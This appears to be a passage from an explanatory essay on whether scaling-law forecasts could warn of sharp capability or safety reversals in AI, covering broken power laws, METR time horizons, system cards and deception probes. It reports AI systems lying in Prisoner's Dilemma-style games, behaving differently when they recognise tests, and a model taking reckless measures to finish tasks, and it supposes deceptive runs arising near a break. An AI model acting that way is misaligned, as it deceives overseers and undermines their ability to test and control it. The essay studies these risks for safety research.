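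Cheng and colleagues explain such shifts with a model in which the network first picks a strategy and then carries it out. A strategy that the network rarely tries rarely earns a reward, so its share grows slowly at first and faster once it becomes common, which is one reason for an S-shaped curve. After training, 12.7 percent of the Qwen model's responses used a strategy that was absent from 16 responses by the original model to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 original responses compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later ones used a faster search. The faster method may have been present before training but too rare to show up in a small sample, so a forecaster could miss it.

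Meta reports both smooth and abrupt changes in Muse Spark. Success on training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps, and scores on new problems improved smoothly. On some tests, including the AIME mathematics competition, a penalty on long reasoning caused what Meta calls a "phase transition". The model first improved by reasoning at greater length, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its answers again. Meta does not claim to have predicted when the reasoning would shorten.

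### Faster progress by date

Measured by calendar time, AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, estimates that the best score on the index began growing about 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Its January 2026 update (METR, 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full period since 2019. That is growth of about 17-fold a year at the faster rate, compared with about 3.6-fold at the slower one.

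METR revised its method in March 2026, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. That would lengthen an 89-day doubling time, measured over two years, by only a few days. Other caveats matter more. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are not long enough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Measuring the task length at which models succeed 99 percent of the time would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

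Developers changed their training methods between 2019 and 2026, so these accelerations are not sharp left turns in the sense of a broken scaling law. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased the compute for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. On a smaller scale, a developer who adopts the precision change that raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 moves to a better scaling curve, so progress plotted by date speeds up even though neither curve has a break.

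Researchers also found these breaks only after they happened. Epoch AI's estimate of a break in April 2024 used data up to December 2025. Two line segments with a freely chosen meeting point will always fit past data at least as well as one line, so the fit alone is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the change.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows how sensitive such a fit can be. Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, using a statistical method that places model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. It then fitted two straight lines to its best models over time. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three models was used as the point where the slope changes.

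After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the identifiable gains to human research, but said it could not publish the supporting details. It also did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a different choice of benchmarks could raise or lower its score. The model was about 5.8 points above the old trend, which had risen 13.6 points a year, so it was roughly five months ahead. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above that trend. In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) concluded that this model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview either. These later results show how much a trend by date depends on which models a company releases. They don't show that Mythos Preview's gains were a fluke, because the two Opus models were not larger versions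 of it.

In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which it judged to be on trend. It concluded that if trends held, further development would pose low risk from the threats it had studied, even under an aggressive six-month extrapolation, but said it could not rule out significant breaks in the trend.

From that starting point, a 196-day doubling time gives about 5 hours after six months, and an 89-day doubling time gives about 11 hours. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, only about four months after the starting point, and estimated at least 16 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, Mythos Preview came from another developer, and 16 hours is the limit of reliable measurement. Still, it suggests that frontier models improved faster than either trend predicted.

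The uncertainty in each measurement makes a break hard to recognize at the time. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* reports that several models of 2025, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, reached their horizons one to three months ahead of METR's original seven-month trend. But METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which would take about 14 months to cross at the old rate. One model arriving a few months early is therefore little evidence of a break, though a run of early models is stronger evidence.

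### Safety measures that improve and then get worse

Caballero expects some of the most important reversals to occur in measures of safety. He has described alignment as a collection of inverse scaling problems, meaning problems on which more compute, data and parameters don't bring steady improvement. His examples are interpretability (how well people can understand a system's workings) and controllability (how well they can direct it). As a thought experiment, he suggests that both might improve for a long time and then decline once the system surpasses human understanding. He has no measurements of such a reversal.

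A broken power law can represent a turn in harmful behaviour, but the score may keep improving well after the break has begun to affect it. Suppose a measure of failed control falls with a slope of 0.3, and a break with *f* = 1 changes the slope to −0.2, so that failures eventually rise. At one tenth of the break's scale, failures are about 5 percent above the old line but still falling with a slope of 0.25. They reach their lowest point at 1.5 times the break's scale, so a developer who waits for the score to get worse will already have passed the break. If the old line is known and the scatter is 5 percent, about five runs at one tenth of the break's scale would be enough to detect the bend. With a sharper break, the deviation at that scale would be much smaller.

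Researchers could easily mistake another effect for this reversal. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers used to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Their robustness score rose from 0.652 in a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.759 at 4 billion, then fell to 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485 at 27 billion, about what guessing would give. The decline resembles the one Caballero predicted, but it came from the probes' training data, not the size of the model. After the researchers trained the probes on more varied writing styles, the scores were 0.979 at 4 billion parameters and 0.983 at 27 billion.

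Even the improved probes may not detect deception itself, because they responded to prompts that encouraged deception whether or not the model's answer was deceptive. An accurate forecast of their scores could therefore be a poor guide to how often a model deceives.

### Would the trial runs themselves be dangerous?

Forecasting a harmful turn from runs near a break could require building the systems that developers want to avoid. Trazzi asked in the interview whether a run close to the break might already be deceptive. Caballero found the worry plausible but answered that behavior doesn't become dramatic until after the break. He said that with enough compute for a very large number of seeds, a forecaster doesn't need runs from where the slope is steepest.

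The formula supports part of this reply. In the earlier worked example with *f* = 0.1, the slope at the break is already halfway to its new value, but the error is only 6 percent below the old line, and the large gains come later.

His own experiment supports it less well. The four-digit addition forecast needed runs at about 1.7 times the location of the break, where the error in the worked example is already 39 percent below the trend from before the break. Even without noise, the forecast needed data up to the break. For a break that sharp, a standard fit would need to include runs where the change was already under way.

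Training with many seeds also raises the chance of producing a harmful model. Zhao and colleagues found that, near the point where an ability appears, some runs have it fully and others not at all. If one run in a hundred near a break produced a deceptive model, a thousand runs would produce about ten, while the average score would barely change. The danger from those ten would depend on their abilities and on how well the developer contained them. A tiny network that lies in a test can do little harm, but it may also be of little use for forecasting how a frontier model will behave, and runs large enough to be informative are more likely to be risky.

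### Has anyone forecast deception?

Caballero and colleagues hope that their formula will help forecast deception and dishonesty. They fitted it to adversarial robustness, fairness, calibration and the helpfulness of a model trained on human feedback, but none of these measures how often a model deliberately misleads. They acknowledge that better forecasts might advance capabilities more than safety, but argue that safety researchers could also use the formula to predict how their own methods scale.

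No published study appears to have fitted a broken power law to deception, or to have forecast a larger model's rate of deception before it was trained. The closest result is in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which plots two deception scores for open models against parameter count. Both scores tended to fall as models grew, but the trend was weak, with model size accounting for only about 34 and 36 percent of the variation. Newer versions within a family sometimes scored better and sometimes worse.

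Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, found a different pattern. They had 18 models play simple games similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each model could send messages before choosing an action. Even without instructions to deceive, all of them misrepresented their actions in at least some conditions, usually more often when lying benefited them. Models that reasoned better tended to do it more. The two results are compatible, because parameter count is a poor guide to reasoning ability across model families, and lying in a game may differ from the behavior in the other test. Together, they leave even the direction of the trend uncertain.

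Caballero sees measurement as the hard part, because a deceptive system may give no sign of which test would expose it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this harder. Apollo Research found that a nearly finished version of Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. The model often identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should therefore be honest. Meta's safety report (2026) describes a follow-up that found signs of changed behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

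If larger models recognize tests more often, their test scores can improve while their behavior outside tests stays the same. Suppose four models of increasing size all deceive in 10 percent of real cases but never when they recognize a test. If they recognize 0, 20, 50 and 80 percent of tests, their measured rates of deception are 10, 8, 5 and 2 percent. A curve fitted to those rates would wrongly predict that still larger models will deceive less in real cases, and running more seeds would make the prediction more precise without correcting it.

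### Would a performance forecast warn of Soares's turn?

Soares fears that a system's competence will carry over to new domains but its good behavior will not. A performance forecast could help even without a way to measure hidden aims. If a developer forecast that a broad measure of competence was about to rise much faster, they could stop before the turn, restrict what the system can access and run more demanding tests. Taylor and Bergen link better reasoning to more frequent deception, which is one reason to take such a forecast seriously.

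Such forecasts may not work for the sharp left turn Soares describes. GPT-4's loss and HumanEval results were predictable partly because smaller models could already do the task a little. Soares is concerned with domains far outside training, where there may be no earlier scores to fit. The turn could also come from a new method. Anthropic traced the gains behind Mythos Preview to new research, and a curve fitted to models built without that research could not have included its effect.

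Forecasts of good behavior could even increase the danger he describes. He expects alignment scores to improve before the turn, so even an accurate forecast of those scores would reassure people just before the turn. Failures can also become more serious as they become rarer. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as more reliable and better aligned than its earlier models, and gave it more freedom as a result. Anthropic also reported that, on the rare occasions when the model failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a task. If failures become ten times rarer but each does a hundred times as much harm, the expected harm rises tenfold while a plot of the failure rate shows only improvement.

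A predicted jump in broad competence is therefore a good reason to slow down, even if nobody knows how the system will behave afterwards. But a predicted straight line is a poor reason to proceed, because the runs a developer can afford may show no sign of a sharp break, and the curve may not measure the behavior that matters.
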